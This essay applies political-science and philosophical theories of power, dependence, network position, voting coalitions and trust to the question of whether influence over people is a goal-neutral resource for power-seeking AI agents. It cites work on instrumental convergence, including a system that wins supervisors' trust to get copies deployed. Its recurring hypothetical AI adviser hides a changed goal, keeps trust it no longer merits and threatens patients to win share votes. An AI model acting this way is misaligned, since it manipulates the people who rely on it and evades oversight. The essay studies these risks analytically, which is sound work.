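# Influence and Social Power as Resources for AI Agents: Why Their Value Depends on the Goal

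## What does it mean to say that power over people is a relation?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI often argue that an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal, would find certain resources useful for almost any goal. The usual examples are money and computing power, and influence over people is often included too. Political scientists and sociologists have studied influence for much longer, and many of them hold that it differs in kind from money. They argue that influence exists between particular people in particular matters, so a party that has it for one purpose may lack it for another.

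Suppose one AI agent owns a million dollars, and a million people trust another on medical questions. They describe their symptoms to it and mostly follow its advice. Both agents have been working to improve public health. Then each agent's final goal (what it wants for its own sake) changes, and both set out to gain control of a shipping company. The first agent can buy shares with its dollars as easily as it bought vaccines. The second still has its million followers, but they trust it about medicine, and few people ask a medical adviser how to vote their shares. Some might listen anyway after years of good advice. Others might notice its odd new interest in shipping and stop trusting its medical advice too.

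Both agents hold a resource, which is anything an agent can use to bring about an outcome. The second agent, the adviser, holds power over people, which is the standing ability to influence them. Influence is an actual change that one party causes in what another believes or does, as when a patient takes a drug she would otherwise have left in the cupboard. The adviser has power even while nobody is asking it anything. The scope of its power is the matters in which it can influence people (here, decisions about health), and the domain is the people it can influence. They may follow it out of dependence, because they need answers they cannot get elsewhere, or because of its legitimacy, meaning they believe it is entitled to direct them in that matter.

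### Dahl's definition

Most of this vocabulary comes from a short period in American political science. Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do". Under this definition, a man who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right has no power over them if they were going to keep right anyway, even though they all do as he says. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power over the drivers.

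Dahl puts this into a simple formula. Let *p*₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and *p*₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is the difference:

*M* = *p*₁ − *p*₂

His example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely asks him to read it, the chance stays at one in a hundred, so *M* is zero. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, and *M* is 0.98. Only the means differs between the two cases. Dahl distinguishes the means (here the threat) from the base of power, which is whatever A can exploit (here the right to fail a student). A base is inert until someone uses it. A president's veto and a bank balance are both bases, and a list of such bases is not enough to predict what other people will do.

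*M* can also be negative. If a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably sends the boy off swimming, the father has a large effect, but in the wrong direction. Dahl admits that people do not ordinarily call this power. Max Weber's older definition, which Who Rules America's *Studying Power* sets beside Dahl's, would exclude it, because Weber meant the chance of realizing one's own will even against resistance. The sign matters for an agent with a goal, because the ability to change what people do is useful only if the agent can direct the change toward that goal.

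The formula measures power to get one response from one set of people. Dahl concluded that there was no satisfying way to add up several such measures. For example, he can get ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather leave town, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thinks no one can say which of them has more power without first deciding that the two sets of people and responses are comparable, and that decision depends on what the comparison is for.

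Dahl reports a study, done with two colleagues, which suggests that this point matters in practice because people who are powerful in one matter may have little power in another. The study ranked the 34 United States senators who had sat continuously from 1946 to 1954 by their influence over the Senate's votes, once on foreign policy and once on tax and economic policy. Of the twelve senators in the top group on tax, only three were also in the top group on foreign policy, and six were in the bottom one. The mismatch is more striking because all 34 held the same office, with the same formal vote.

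The measure was rough, though, because nobody had recorded what the senators did before each vote. The study instead used the votes as a sign of which side a senator had worked for. Dahl saw that a senator who waits to see which side is winning and then joins it will look powerful, and he called this the problem of the chameleon. A trustworthy measure needs a record of who moved first. Dahl gives the example of a company president whose every new policy secures compliance. An investigator then finds that the head of the sales department had proposed each policy to him beforehand.

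Some years before Dahl, Lasswell and Kaplan, in *Power and Society* (1950), had already tied power to relations between persons and to what those persons value. They insisted that any statement about power name its scope and its domain. They also warned that power rests on different bases in different cultures, and on different bases within one culture, so that only inquiry into what the parties actually do can settle which base works where. "Political analysis must be contextual" is their own summary. (Dahl's terms differ slightly here: he uses "domain" as another word for the base of power, where later writers mean the people over whom someone has it.)

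### Baldwin's bridge hand

Students of international politics were slow to adopt this idea and kept treating power as a stock that a country owns. By the 1970s, some events were hard to explain that way. The United States had failed to get its way in Vietnam despite its soldiers and nuclear weapons, and small allies seemed to have surprising influence over large ones. Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, calls this the "paradox of unrealized power" and compares two ways of explaining it.

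A country that seems powerful may fail to get its way because its resources don't suit its goal. Baldwin compares it to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". He prefers this to the usual explanation, that the country had the power but lacked the skill or the will to use it, which he puts as "He had the cards but played them poorly". In the version Baldwin prefers, the player may have made no mistake, and the error is the observer's, for valuing the hand without asking which game it was for.

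Baldwin's main objection to blaming the player is that an analyst who does so can never be proved wrong. The analyst could credit a country with any absurd asset (two-headed goats are one of Baldwin's suggestions) and blame poor leadership when it loses a war. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, makes the same complaint about the claim that the United States lacked the "will" in Vietnam, because that claim can be made to fit any outcome after the event.

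Baldwin borrows the term "policy-contingency framework" from Harold and Margaret Sprout, two earlier scholars of international politics. The framework specifies who is trying, or might try, to get whom to do what. Baldwin argues that without one, an analyst can't tell whether something is a power resource. A pleasant smile may be enough to get the boss's attention, but getting a raise may take a threat to quit. Nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack, but a candidate who threatened voters with them in a New Haven mayoral election would be certain to lose. The weapons would be a liability in the election, whereas the smile might only fail to win a raise. The medical adviser whose patients grow suspicious of its interest in shipping has a milder version of the candidate's problem.

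An asset's value can reverse like this because power depends partly on the other party. Baldwin writes that power is "never inherent in properties of A", the party exercising it. It depends on how those properties relate to the values of B, the other party, so threatening to beat a masochist gives A no power. Guzzini gives the example of a gun, which gives its holder power in an ordinary robbery but none over someone who wants to die.

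For a specimen of the opposite view Baldwin turns to Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, who had published a formula for the power of nations:

perceived power = (population and territory + economic capability + military capability) × (strategic purpose + will)

Cline applied his formula to forty countries and gave the United States 35 units and the Soviet Union 67.5. Much of the gap comes from the second bracket, where Cline gave high marks for clear plans of international aggrandizement. He gave Soviet strategy 0.8 and American strategy 0.3. So although the score looks like a measure of power in general, it depends on a view about what power is for. Baldwin found Cline's preferred American strategy only towards the end of the book. Baldwin accepts that one can speak of power that nobody is using, but he argues that such talk assumes at least a hypothetical purpose, which the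 analyst should state at the start.

According to Guzzini, the drawback of this approach is weaker prediction. If analysts must study the values of both parties before they can identify any resource, their analysis may apply only to particular cases and support no forecast about the next one. Baldwin replies that frameworks can be as broad or as narrow as the question requires, and that specifying them improves forecasts. For example, it is easier to judge whether an architect has enough materials after learning whether he plans a birdhouse or a cathedral. A resource is fungible if it can be used for many purposes, or exchanged for other resources, with little loss. Baldwin thinks no power resource is nearly as fungible as money, and he proposes that analysts start by assuming low fungibility and revise that assumption as they find evidence of wider use.

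That is a rule about the burden of proof, and Baldwin's examples do not establish much more. The example of a nuclear threat in a city election shows that one resource can fail badly in one setting, but not how often ordinary resources fail in ordinary settings. Money can fail too, and Baldwin lists it among the things that become liabilities in some circumstances. There may therefore be a large difference of degree between money and trust, but we need evidence to know how large.

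### How influence joined the list of useful means

The argument about AI starts with the agent. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would try to improve themselves, keep their goals from being altered, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea instrumental convergence. His thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because they have instrumental reasons to do so. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves conditions under which the thesis holds, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*,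 uses decision theory to examine whether it is true.

Other people hardly appear in these early lists, except perhaps as one sort of resource. Later writers name them explicitly. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, a report for the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) lists "social influence" alongside money, material goods, computing power, infrastructure, energy and skilled labour. He argues that an AI system capable of planning well will try to gain control of such resources if that would help it reach its objectives, and that they do help with a very wide variety of objectives.

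Carlsmith illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. The agents received no reward for touching the blocks and ramps in their environment, yet they learned to take them and lock them in place, because whoever controlled the blocks tended to win. The experiment illustrates convergence well, since hiders and seekers had opposite goals but competed for the same objects. But a ramp works equally well for anyone who pushes it, whatever their goal, while people can stop cooperating when they learn what their help is for. The experiment therefore does not directly support the last item in Carlsmith's list.

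*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) lists influence separately from acquiring tools and resources among the means that would help with many final goals. It describes this influence as an AI system "convincing other agents to do what it wants", whether by manipulating them or by forming coalitions with them. In one of the paper's examples, a system that earns high reward during training makes its human supervisors more likely to trust it and to deploy copies of it, which leaves it better placed to pursue whatever long-term goal it has. This is a stronger case than the ramps because the trust comes from people and would help with many different goals. The system's influence also has a definite domain, which is particular supervisors, and a definite scope, which is their decision whether to deploy a system that they believe will do its job.

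The claim that influence is useful for almost any goal can mean two things. The first is that almost every goal goes better with some people's cooperation, which few would dispute. Carlsmith writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and on Dahl's definition that is right, provided the power covers the people and matters that the objective involves. The second is that the same influence, once an agent has gathered it, would serve almost any goal. Influence would then be a goal-neutral resource, one that helps about equally whatever the agent's final goal is. For money, the second claim follows fairly easily from the first, because the same dollars can help with different projects. For influence, it doesn't follow, as Baldwin's bridge hand illustrates. An agent that is good at winning people over would keep that skill if its aim changed, and might soon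 build new influence to suit, but its existing influence over the million patients might not help with the new aim.

This raises two questions. The first is about transfer, the share of influence built for one aim that remains usable for another. If the medical adviser turns to shipping, it might keep most of its influence over its followers, keep a little, or end up worse off than a stranger. The second is about goal exposure, which is how much an observer learns about an agent's final goal by watching what it gathers. Watching the first agent accumulate dollars reveals almost nothing about what the dollars are for, but watching whose trust the second agent tries to win, and on which matters, may reveal more. The answers are probably connected, since an agent whose influence transfers badly has to choose whom to influence with its goal already in mind. But an agent could also seek influence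 over a wide variety of people to hide its goal, and whether that would work depends on what makes people follow anyone.

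## How do dependence, network position and coalitions give one party power over another?

People often give way to someone because they need something from that person and can't easily get it elsewhere. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) builds a theory of power on this observation. Like Dahl, Emerson objected to treating power as something a person simply has. Researchers in his day would rank a town's residents by power, but power can run in a circle that no ranking can represent, with X dominating Y, Y dominating Z, and Z dominating X.

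### Dependence

In Emerson's theory, B depends on A when A can help or hinder B in getting something that B wants. B's dependence rises with B's "motivational investment", which is how much B cares about the goals that A can help or hinder. It falls as B gains other ways to reach those goals, after allowing for what the other ways cost. Emerson does not say exactly how the two combine, because he thought only observation could settle that. He defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and he sets it equal to B's dependence:

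power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

He needs two equations because in most relations each party depends somewhat on the other. A's power advantage is its power over B minus B's power over it. When the advantage is zero, the relation is balanced, but each party can still have power over the other. Two inseparable friends have a balanced relation, and so do two casual acquaintances, but the friends can get each other to do much more.

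One of Emerson's examples is a man who needs a loan to build a house. The lender has more power over him the more he wants the house, and less the more lenders there are. If he decides to rent instead, the lender loses its power over him, although it has as much money as before. The power of the medical adviser from the previous section also depends partly on what its patients want and where else they can get it. It would lose power over them if a good free clinic opened nearby, even if its advice were as good as ever.

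The adviser's power also varies with its own goals, for two reasons. The first is that its patients may be able to do what one goal requires but not what another does. The second comes from Emerson's second equation. While the adviser wants people to be healthy, it needs its patients to describe their symptoms honestly and take their medicine, so they have some power over it. Once it wants a shipping company instead, it needs the few patients who own shares, and the rest have little to offer or refuse. Its power advantage over most of its patients is then larger, but they are nearly useless to it.

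Emerson mentions two experiments that support the dependence idea. Group members conformed more to the group's demands if they had invested more in it, and less if other groups would accept them. These results fit both halves of his definition of dependence, though they concern small groups and only one kind of compliance.

The theory also partly supports the view that influence is a general-purpose resource. Emerson deliberately did not restrict power to one kind of action. If someone depends on a friend for love and respect, he writes, the friend may be able to draw him into crimes he would normally refuse to commit. The medical adviser could likewise tell its patients that it will answer no more questions unless they vote their shares as it asks. A shareholder gives up little by doing so, so a patient who badly needs the answers would probably agree. This works even if the patient thinks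 the adviser knows nothing about shipping. But the adviser has to make a threat, which gives every patient a reason to look for another adviser.

### What the weaker side can do about it

Emerson expects unbalanced relations to be unstable because the stronger side tends to use its advantage, and the weaker side then looks for relief. He illustrates the possible responses with children at play, here called Ann, Ben and Carl. At first, Ann and Ben are each other's only playmates, and they take turns choosing games. Then Carl moves into the neighbourhood and meets Ann but not Ben. Ann now needs Ben less, while Ben needs her as much as before. Emerson predicts that Ann will slowly come to dominate Ben, even if neither of them understands why.

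Ben can restore the balance in four ways:

- He can lose interest in playing with other children, so that Ann has less to withhold. Emerson calls this withdrawal.
- He can find other playmates, either new children or Carl himself. Carl has the same reason to want another friend, since Ann is his only playmate too.
- He can give Ann status, for example by praising her or deferring to her, so that she comes to value his company more. Emerson thinks this is common because prestige means a lot to many who receive it and costs little to give.
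- He can form a coalition with Carl, so that Ann must deal with both of them together or play alone.

Withdrawal and new playmates make Ben less dependent on Ann, while status and a coalition make Ann more dependent on him. If Ben and Carl are only friends, each has someone else to play with when Ann is difficult, but if they form a coalition, Ann can no longer play one off against the other. Emerson reads Marx's call to the workers of the world as a call for this kind of coalition. He also compares Ann to a sole lender facing many builders, since the builders would welcome any new lender.

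The weaker side may also change its values so that giving in hurts less, which Emerson calls "cost reduction". This leaves the imbalance as it was. His examples include children who adopt their parents' rules as their own and people who come to identify with an aggressor. Ben might decide that he likes Ann's games best anyway. Ann could still make new demands of him, and he would now resist some of them less.

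Emerson says that predicting which response will occur requires studying the particular case. The theory allows four responses and a fifth adjustment, so it can fit most of what might happen, which is the same weakness Guzzini found in Baldwin's approach. But it does identify which facts to look for. For example, we should expect the medical adviser's threats to fail sooner if patients could easily switch to a rival.

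Two of the four responses also depend on what the stronger party wants. Ben can win Ann over with praise because she enjoys praise, and a coalition can put pressure on her because she wants someone to play with. An AI agent whose goal required nothing from its followers would have no use for their praise, and their joint refusal to cooperate would not hinder it. Those followers could still withdraw or find alternatives. So people's ability to restrain a powerful agent depends partly on its final goal, and those least useful to it may have the fewest ways to do so.

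Emerson extends the idea of coalitions to authority inside organisations. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty support the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, the faculty would side with the professor. Power that depends on a group therefore covers only what the group will support, unlike a friend's power to lead someone into crime.

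### Position in a network

When Carl arrives, Ann gains power over Ben even though nothing has changed directly between them. To know how much power one person has over another, we may therefore need to look at the whole network of relations around them. Many researchers assumed that the most central person in a network would have the most power. They had some evidence for this, since in experiments that restricted who could send messages to whom, the person in the middle typically became the leader.

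Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi tested the assumption for bargaining in *The Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1983). Bonacich's *Power and Centrality* (1987) describes their design and reanalyses their results. In the simplest network Bonacich discusses, five people were connected in a line (A–B–C–D–E). Each pair of neighbours could divide 24 points, and the two people at the ends could divide eight, if they agreed on a split. Each person could take part in only one negotiation per round.

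B and D did best in the experiment, although C is in the middle and is the most central person by every conventional measure. When B and D dealt with C, they made an average of 13.97 of the 24 points, leaving C with about 10. When they dealt with the person at their end of the line, they made 15.43, leaving that person with about 8.6. An even split would have given each person 12.

Five people can form at most two pairs, so at least one person misses out on the 24-point deals each round. There are three ways to form two such pairs. If A deals with B and D deals with E, C misses out. If B deals with C and D deals with E, A misses out. If A deals with B and C deals with D, E misses out. B and D get a deal in all three. C has as many partners as B, but both of C's partners can turn to someone else who badly needs them, whereas A can get 24 points only by dealing with B.

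The experiment tested only this line of five people. The researchers also simulated it, along with networks of seven, ten and thirteen people, and the people in positions like B's made the most profit in every network. They averaged between 15.21 and 20.00 points per deal, depending on the network and the partner. In the simulated line of five, they averaged 16.96 points against C and 17.94 against the ends. This advantage was larger than the one measured in the experiment, so real people used their position less fully than the simulated ones did.

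Bonacich's paper offers a formula that covers both the messages and the bargaining. Let *R* be a table with a 1 wherever two people have a link and a 0 everywhere else, let *I* be the identity matrix, and let **1** be a column of ones. The scores of everyone in the network are then

*c*(α, β) = α(*I* − β*R*)⁻¹*R***1**

The scale factor α changes all the scores in proportion, so it does not affect their order. If we set it to 1, each person's score is their number of links plus β times the sum of the scores of the people they are linked to. Having well-connected neighbours raises a person's score when β is positive and lowers it when β is negative. When β is zero, only the number of links counts.

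For the line of five, the two halves mirror each other, so D has the same score as B, and E has the same score as A. If each letter stands for that person's score, this leaves three equations:

A = 1 + βB

B = 2 + β(A + C)

C = 2 + 2βB

With β = 0.2, substituting the first and third equations into the second gives B = 2.6 + 0.12B, so B is 2.6 ÷ 0.88, or about 2.95. Putting this value back into the first and third equations gives the other scores. With β = −0.2, the same steps give B = 1.4 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.59.

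| β | A and E (ends) | B and D | C (middle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1.59 | 2.95 | 3.18 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.2 | 0.68 | 1.59 | 1.36 |

A positive β suits the spread of information, because a message has to reach a person before that person can pass it on. Bonacich shows that β can then stand for the probability that someone who receives a message passes it to any given contact, and a person's score is the expected number of messages they set off. C begins by telling B and D, who have four links in total, so C can expect 0.8 further messages at the next step. B begins by telling A and C, who have only three links in total, so B can expect 0.6 and scores lower than C.

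A negative β can't be read as a probability, but it suits bargaining, where a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another. The links that helped C now count against it because they give its partners alternatives. C loses 0.8 at that step and B loses only 0.6, so B now scores higher than C. The order of the scores, with B and D first, C next and the ends last, also matches a result that Cook and her colleagues had not predicted. They expected C and the people at the ends to be equally weak, but B and D made less from C than from the ends in the experiment and in every simulation.

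Suppose an AI agent at position C wants to spread a piece of news. It has the best position in the line for that goal. If its goal changes to one that requires good terms from its neighbours, B and D have better positions, even though the agent has kept the same contacts and their trust. Its position is worth less because the agent now uses its links to bargain rather than to pass on news.

The size of β also matters. Suppose a company president gives orders only to the head of the secretarial pool, who gives orders to two secretaries. If β is zero, the head of the pool scores twice as high as the president, because only direct subordinates count. If β is above 0.5, meaning people usually pass orders down the chain, the president scores higher. Bonacich uses a hierarchy of this shape to answer a critic who thought a related measure would rank the head of the pool first.

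Different values of β can put different people first, which some critics might say makes the formula too flexible to be useful. Bonacich replies that the idea of centrality is itself ambiguous, and that no single measure fits both messages and bargaining. But someone still has to choose β, and Rodan (2020), in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, notes that the literature gives little guidance on how. He finds that the choice hardly matters in dense networks where few people have only one link. It matters more in sparse networks such as the line of five, where two members have only one profitable link. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, the scores are rather unstable when the size of β changes, especially if β is negative. The measure also ignores differences in what people have to offer, so C's score would be the same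 if C were the only person selling a vital drug.

People outside the laboratory may also use their position less fully than B and D did. In that experiment, people haggled over points and struck explicit deals. Neuhofer (2016), in *Social Exchange Networks*, surveys many later experiments, including work on emotion and reciprocity. In reciprocal exchange, people do each other favours without first agreeing on terms. *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* tested whether people would use their power less there than in negotiated exchange, and the results only partly supported the specific predictions. In the experiment in *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations*, central people exploited those at the edges less when everyone shared a group identity. So how far people use the power their position gives them depends partly on how they see one another.

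### Votes and coalitions

Voting is a useful case for studying coalitions because the rules define exactly when a coalition wins. In an assembly where three members hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a motion needs 51 to pass, the members' power is very different from their share of the votes. Brodie (2011) calls this a famous example in *Power in Weighted Voting Systems*.

One common way to measure that power is the Banzhaf index, and LibreTexts' *Calculating Power* sets out the steps. First, list every coalition with enough votes to win. Then find the critical members of each one, meaning those without whom it would lose. Finally, divide the number of times each member is critical by the total for all members. In this assembly there are three winning coalitions:

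- The members with 50 and 49 votes win together with 99, and both are critical.
- The members with 50 and 1 votes win together with 51, and both are critical.
- All three members win together with 100, and only the largest is critical, because the other two hold just 50 votes without it.

The largest member is critical three times and the others once each, for a total of five, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one vote, because each can only give the largest member the extra votes it needs.

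This is Emerson's idea of dependence again. The largest member needs a partner but can choose between two, as Ann could after Carl arrived. Each smaller member can pass a motion only with the largest. The smaller members can improve their position by forming a coalition, as Ben and Carl could. If they agree to always vote together, the assembly has two blocs of 50 votes, and neither can pass anything without the other. Each bloc then has an index of 1/2, so the smaller members' joint share rises from 2/5 to 1/2. The largest member might respond by offering one of them a better deal to break the agreement.

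The index treats all these coalitions as equally likely. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) defines the underlying measure as the share of all logically possible divisions of the votes in which a member could have changed the outcome by voting differently. Three members can vote yes or no in eight ways. The largest member could have changed the outcome in six of them, and each of the others in two. These shares are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, and scaling them to add up to one gives the index.

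*Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) explains that giving every coalition the same probability amounts to assuming that members decide independently, which can be far from true. Suppose that the two largest members are rivals who always vote against each other, while the third votes either way. Only four divisions of the votes are possible. If they are equally likely, the largest member is decisive in three, the member with one vote in two, and the member with 49 votes in one. The rivalry makes the smallest member decisive twice as often as the one with 49 votes. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that any such assessment requires information about how the voters behave as well as the voting rule.

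### Power and luck

A member can also get its way often without being powerful. The political theorist Brian Barry defines luck as the probability that someone gets what they want without trying, and decisiveness as how much that probability rises if they try (*Is it better to be powerful or lucky?*, 1980, quoted in Lukes and Haglund, *Power and Luck*, 2005). Power depends on how much opposition someone can overcome, so Barry measures it over the whole range of unfavourable preferences that other people might have. For example, if Mexico's interests tend to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

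In the assembly of three, suppose that the member with 49 votes wants to pass a motion, and that the member with one vote is equally likely to vote either way. If the largest member supports the motion, it is certain to pass. Half the time it would have passed without the 49 votes, because the member with one vote also supported it, so the member with 49 votes has luck of 1/2 and decisiveness of 1/2. If the largest member opposes the motion, it is certain to fail, because the other two have only 50 votes between them, so luck and decisiveness are both zero.

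The member with 49 votes does slightly better when it wants to stop a motion, because the motion fails if it and the third member both vote no, even if the largest member votes yes. Across the eight possible combinations of votes, it gets the result it voted for in all four where it agrees with the largest member and in one of the four where they disagree.

Its power in Barry's sense is the same throughout, because that measure already takes in both the favourable and the unfavourable cases. This bears directly on what happens when an agent's goal changes. Suppose that an AI agent controls the 49 votes and wants what the largest member wants. It passes every motion it cares about. Then it adopts a goal that the largest member opposes. It still has 49 votes and a Banzhaf index of 1/5, and by Barry's definition it is as powerful as before, but it can no longer pass a single motion. So even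 when an agent's power survives a change of aim intact, its success may not. (Scholars dispute whether a measure of power should take account of preferences at all.)

An observer who looks only at results could easily overestimate such an agent's power, as with Dahl's chameleon senator, who joins whichever side is winning. In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) studied this problem in the European Parliament's influence over European Union law. They compared what the Parliament wanted with what it got, then used models of the legislative process to separate its power from its luck in having views similar to those of the other institutions. They found it rather influential under the co-decision procedure, in which it makes law jointly with the member states' governments, but attributed part of its overall success to luck.

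Keith Dowding, another political theorist, took Barry's idea further. He argued that some groups are "systematically lucky", because the way a society works regularly gives them what they want without any effort. His main example is owners of capital. Elected governments want a healthy economy before the next election, so they tend to protect business whether or not business owners ask them to. Dowding considers such a group powerful as well as lucky if it could respond to a challenge to its interests.

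Lukes and Haglund think this draws the line in the wrong place. They argue that owners of capital constrain politicians simply by deciding where to invest, and also influence policy through lobbying and public opinion through the mass media. If outcomes match a group's interests year after year, the match needs explaining, and past uses of power may be part of the explanation. Barry also criticised Dowding's account. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, Dowding (2003) replied that his definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and serve empirical research better.

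Lukes and Haglund's objection is serious for an agent that can change what other people want. Suppose the agent with 49 votes has spent a year persuading the largest member to share its views. The agent's influence produced their agreement, but anyone who starts watching afterwards will think the two members happen to agree and will call the agent lucky. The agreement could also be useful to the agent only while its goal stays the same. If the agent then adopts the opposite goal, a member with 50 votes will oppose it because of its own earlier persuasion.

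## Why do trust and authority hold for some requests and not for others?

In Emerson's theory, power comes from need, but people also follow others they could easily do without. A patient with ten good doctors nearby may still take the pills her own doctor prescribes, because she trusts him. A clerk may file reports the way his manager likes, because he thinks the manager is entitled to decide. Both would probably refuse other requests from the same people. The patient might not let the doctor choose her pension fund, and the clerk would not let the manager choose his church. To see where such influence stops, we need to look at why each of them complies.

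### Trusting someone to do something

Philosophers usually describe trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, most of them also think this form is more basic than simply trusting someone. You might trust a neighbour to water your plants while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that A must rely on B to be competent at X and willing to do it, and must accept the risk that B will let A down. So you might not trust the neighbour with your daughter either because he is bad with children or because he doesn't want to look after her.

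Philosophers disagree most about what makes B willing. The political scientist Russell Hardin thought it was self-interest, an account he called "encapsulated interest". When I trust you in some matter, I expect you to look after my interests there because you want our relationship to continue, so doing so serves your interests too (*Trust and Trustworthiness*, 2002, as reproduced by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records).

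On this account, patients can lose their reason to trust the medical adviser, even about medicine, if they learn that its goal has changed. The adviser knows as much medicine as before, but once it wants a shipping company, it no longer needs most of its patients, so it loses little if bad advice drives them away.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which requires that the other party really is trustworthy. A patient who has had ten years of good advice and doesn't know that the adviser has changed still has justified trust, and she will keep taking the pills. So the adviser can keep its influence for a while after it stops being trustworthy, as long as its patients don't find out.

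On Hardin's account, some changes of goal also make no difference, because B only has to want the relationship to continue, and B can want this for many reasons. If the adviser plans to ask its patients for their votes in five years, it must keep them satisfied until then, so it still has a good reason to prescribe the right pills. An agent with long-range plans might value many of its relationships in this way, whatever its final goal.

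The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to Hardin that fits this case. In its example, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He values the relationship and takes most of their interests into account, so Hardin would have to call him trustworthy. The women would disagree if they knew why he employed them. Similarly, the adviser's patients can rely on it for now, but many would leave if they learned why it was looking after them.

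### Trusting someone's character

The philosopher Annette Baier instead attributes B's willingness to goodwill. She thinks we can feel betrayed by people we trust because we relied on their goodwill. The owner of an alarm clock that fails to ring may be disappointed but has no reason to feel betrayed. Others think trust rests on moral integrity, which would explain how we can trust strangers who have no particular feelings about us. Nancy Nyquist Potter distinguishes "specific trustworthiness", which belongs to certain relationships, from "full trustworthiness", a disposition to be trustworthy toward everyone.

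These kinds of trust should extend to more subjects than Hardin's does. Someone who cares about me will presumably care how I fare in most matters, and an honest person will be honest about most things. If patients believed the adviser was fully trustworthy, they would have some reason to listen when it started talking about shipping. They would still have to consider its competence, because a kind and honest doctor may be a terrible judge of shipping companies. Its competence matters less if it openly asks for their votes as a favour, since patients can grant a favour without thinking it knows anything about ships.

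Some philosophers go further and deny that the three-part form is basic. Paul Faulkner argues that an infant trusts its mother with no particular task in mind. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, noting that hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as love of her *for* something. A defender of the three-part form can reply that trust and love differ in this respect.

Katherine Hawley tries to derive general trust from the three-part kind. In her view, trusting someone to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Trusting them in general means relying on them to meet whatever commitments they have. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers. I rely on her, but I can't complain if she finishes it all one day. If we had arranged to eat together, I could reasonably feel betrayed.

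Hawley's account suggests that trust in an agent to keep its commitments would be useful for many goals. The adviser has committed to giving honest medical advice and has made no commitment about shipping, so its patients' trust does not yet cover shipping. But if they believe that it keeps its commitments, it can make a new one. It might promise to pay every patient who votes as it asks, and they would have reason to believe it. A reputation for keeping promises should therefore retain more of its value when the agent's goal changes than a reputation for good diagnoses would, at least until the new goal gives the agent a reason to break its promises.

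Does this apply to software? The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Jones, who held in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Patients who merely relied on the adviser, as they rely on a thermometer, would still follow its advice, but probably only in matters where it had a record of being right, and it has no such record in shipping.

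Distrust may spread more easily than trust. D'Cruz (2020), in a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, considers whether people can distrust someone in one domain alone or whether distrust typically spreads to others. He thinks this depends on the basis of the distrust, and that doubts about competence may stay within one area of expertise. An AI adviser that gave poor tips about shipping, for example, might keep its medical influence. Doubts about honesty seem more likely to spread, because an adviser that deceives people about shares might also deceive them about pills. If patients suspected that the adviser was using them, it could lose its influence over both shipping and medicine.

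Suspicious patients would also start checking up on the adviser. Baier calls trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. If I say I trust you to drive straight home and then secretly follow your car, it is doubtful that I trust you. A little checking does no harm, and philosophers have found it hard to say how much is too much. But a patient who gets a second opinion on every prescription gives the adviser little influence over what she takes.

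### Orders that people obey without weighing them

Authority is different from trust because people can accept it without thinking that a particular order is wise. The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three grounds on which people regard authority as legitimate:

- Legal authority rests on a belief in enacted rules and in the right of officials to give orders under them. People owe obedience to the rules rather than to the official, who can command only within the powers of the office.
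- Traditional authority rests on long-established custom. Custom binds the ruler too, but it usually leaves some matters to the ruler's discretion.
- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a person who seems to have extraordinary gifts. Neither rules nor custom confine it, but followers may drift away if the leader stops succeeding.

These grounds for authority should respond differently when the holder's aim changes. A tax inspector who takes up a new cause keeps his powers over tax returns but gains none that would help the cause. A prophet who announces a new mission may keep most of his followers, although he has to go on proving himself. If a company appoints an AI agent to schedule its deliveries, the agent's authority is of the legal kind and, like the inspector's, is limited to the job it was given.

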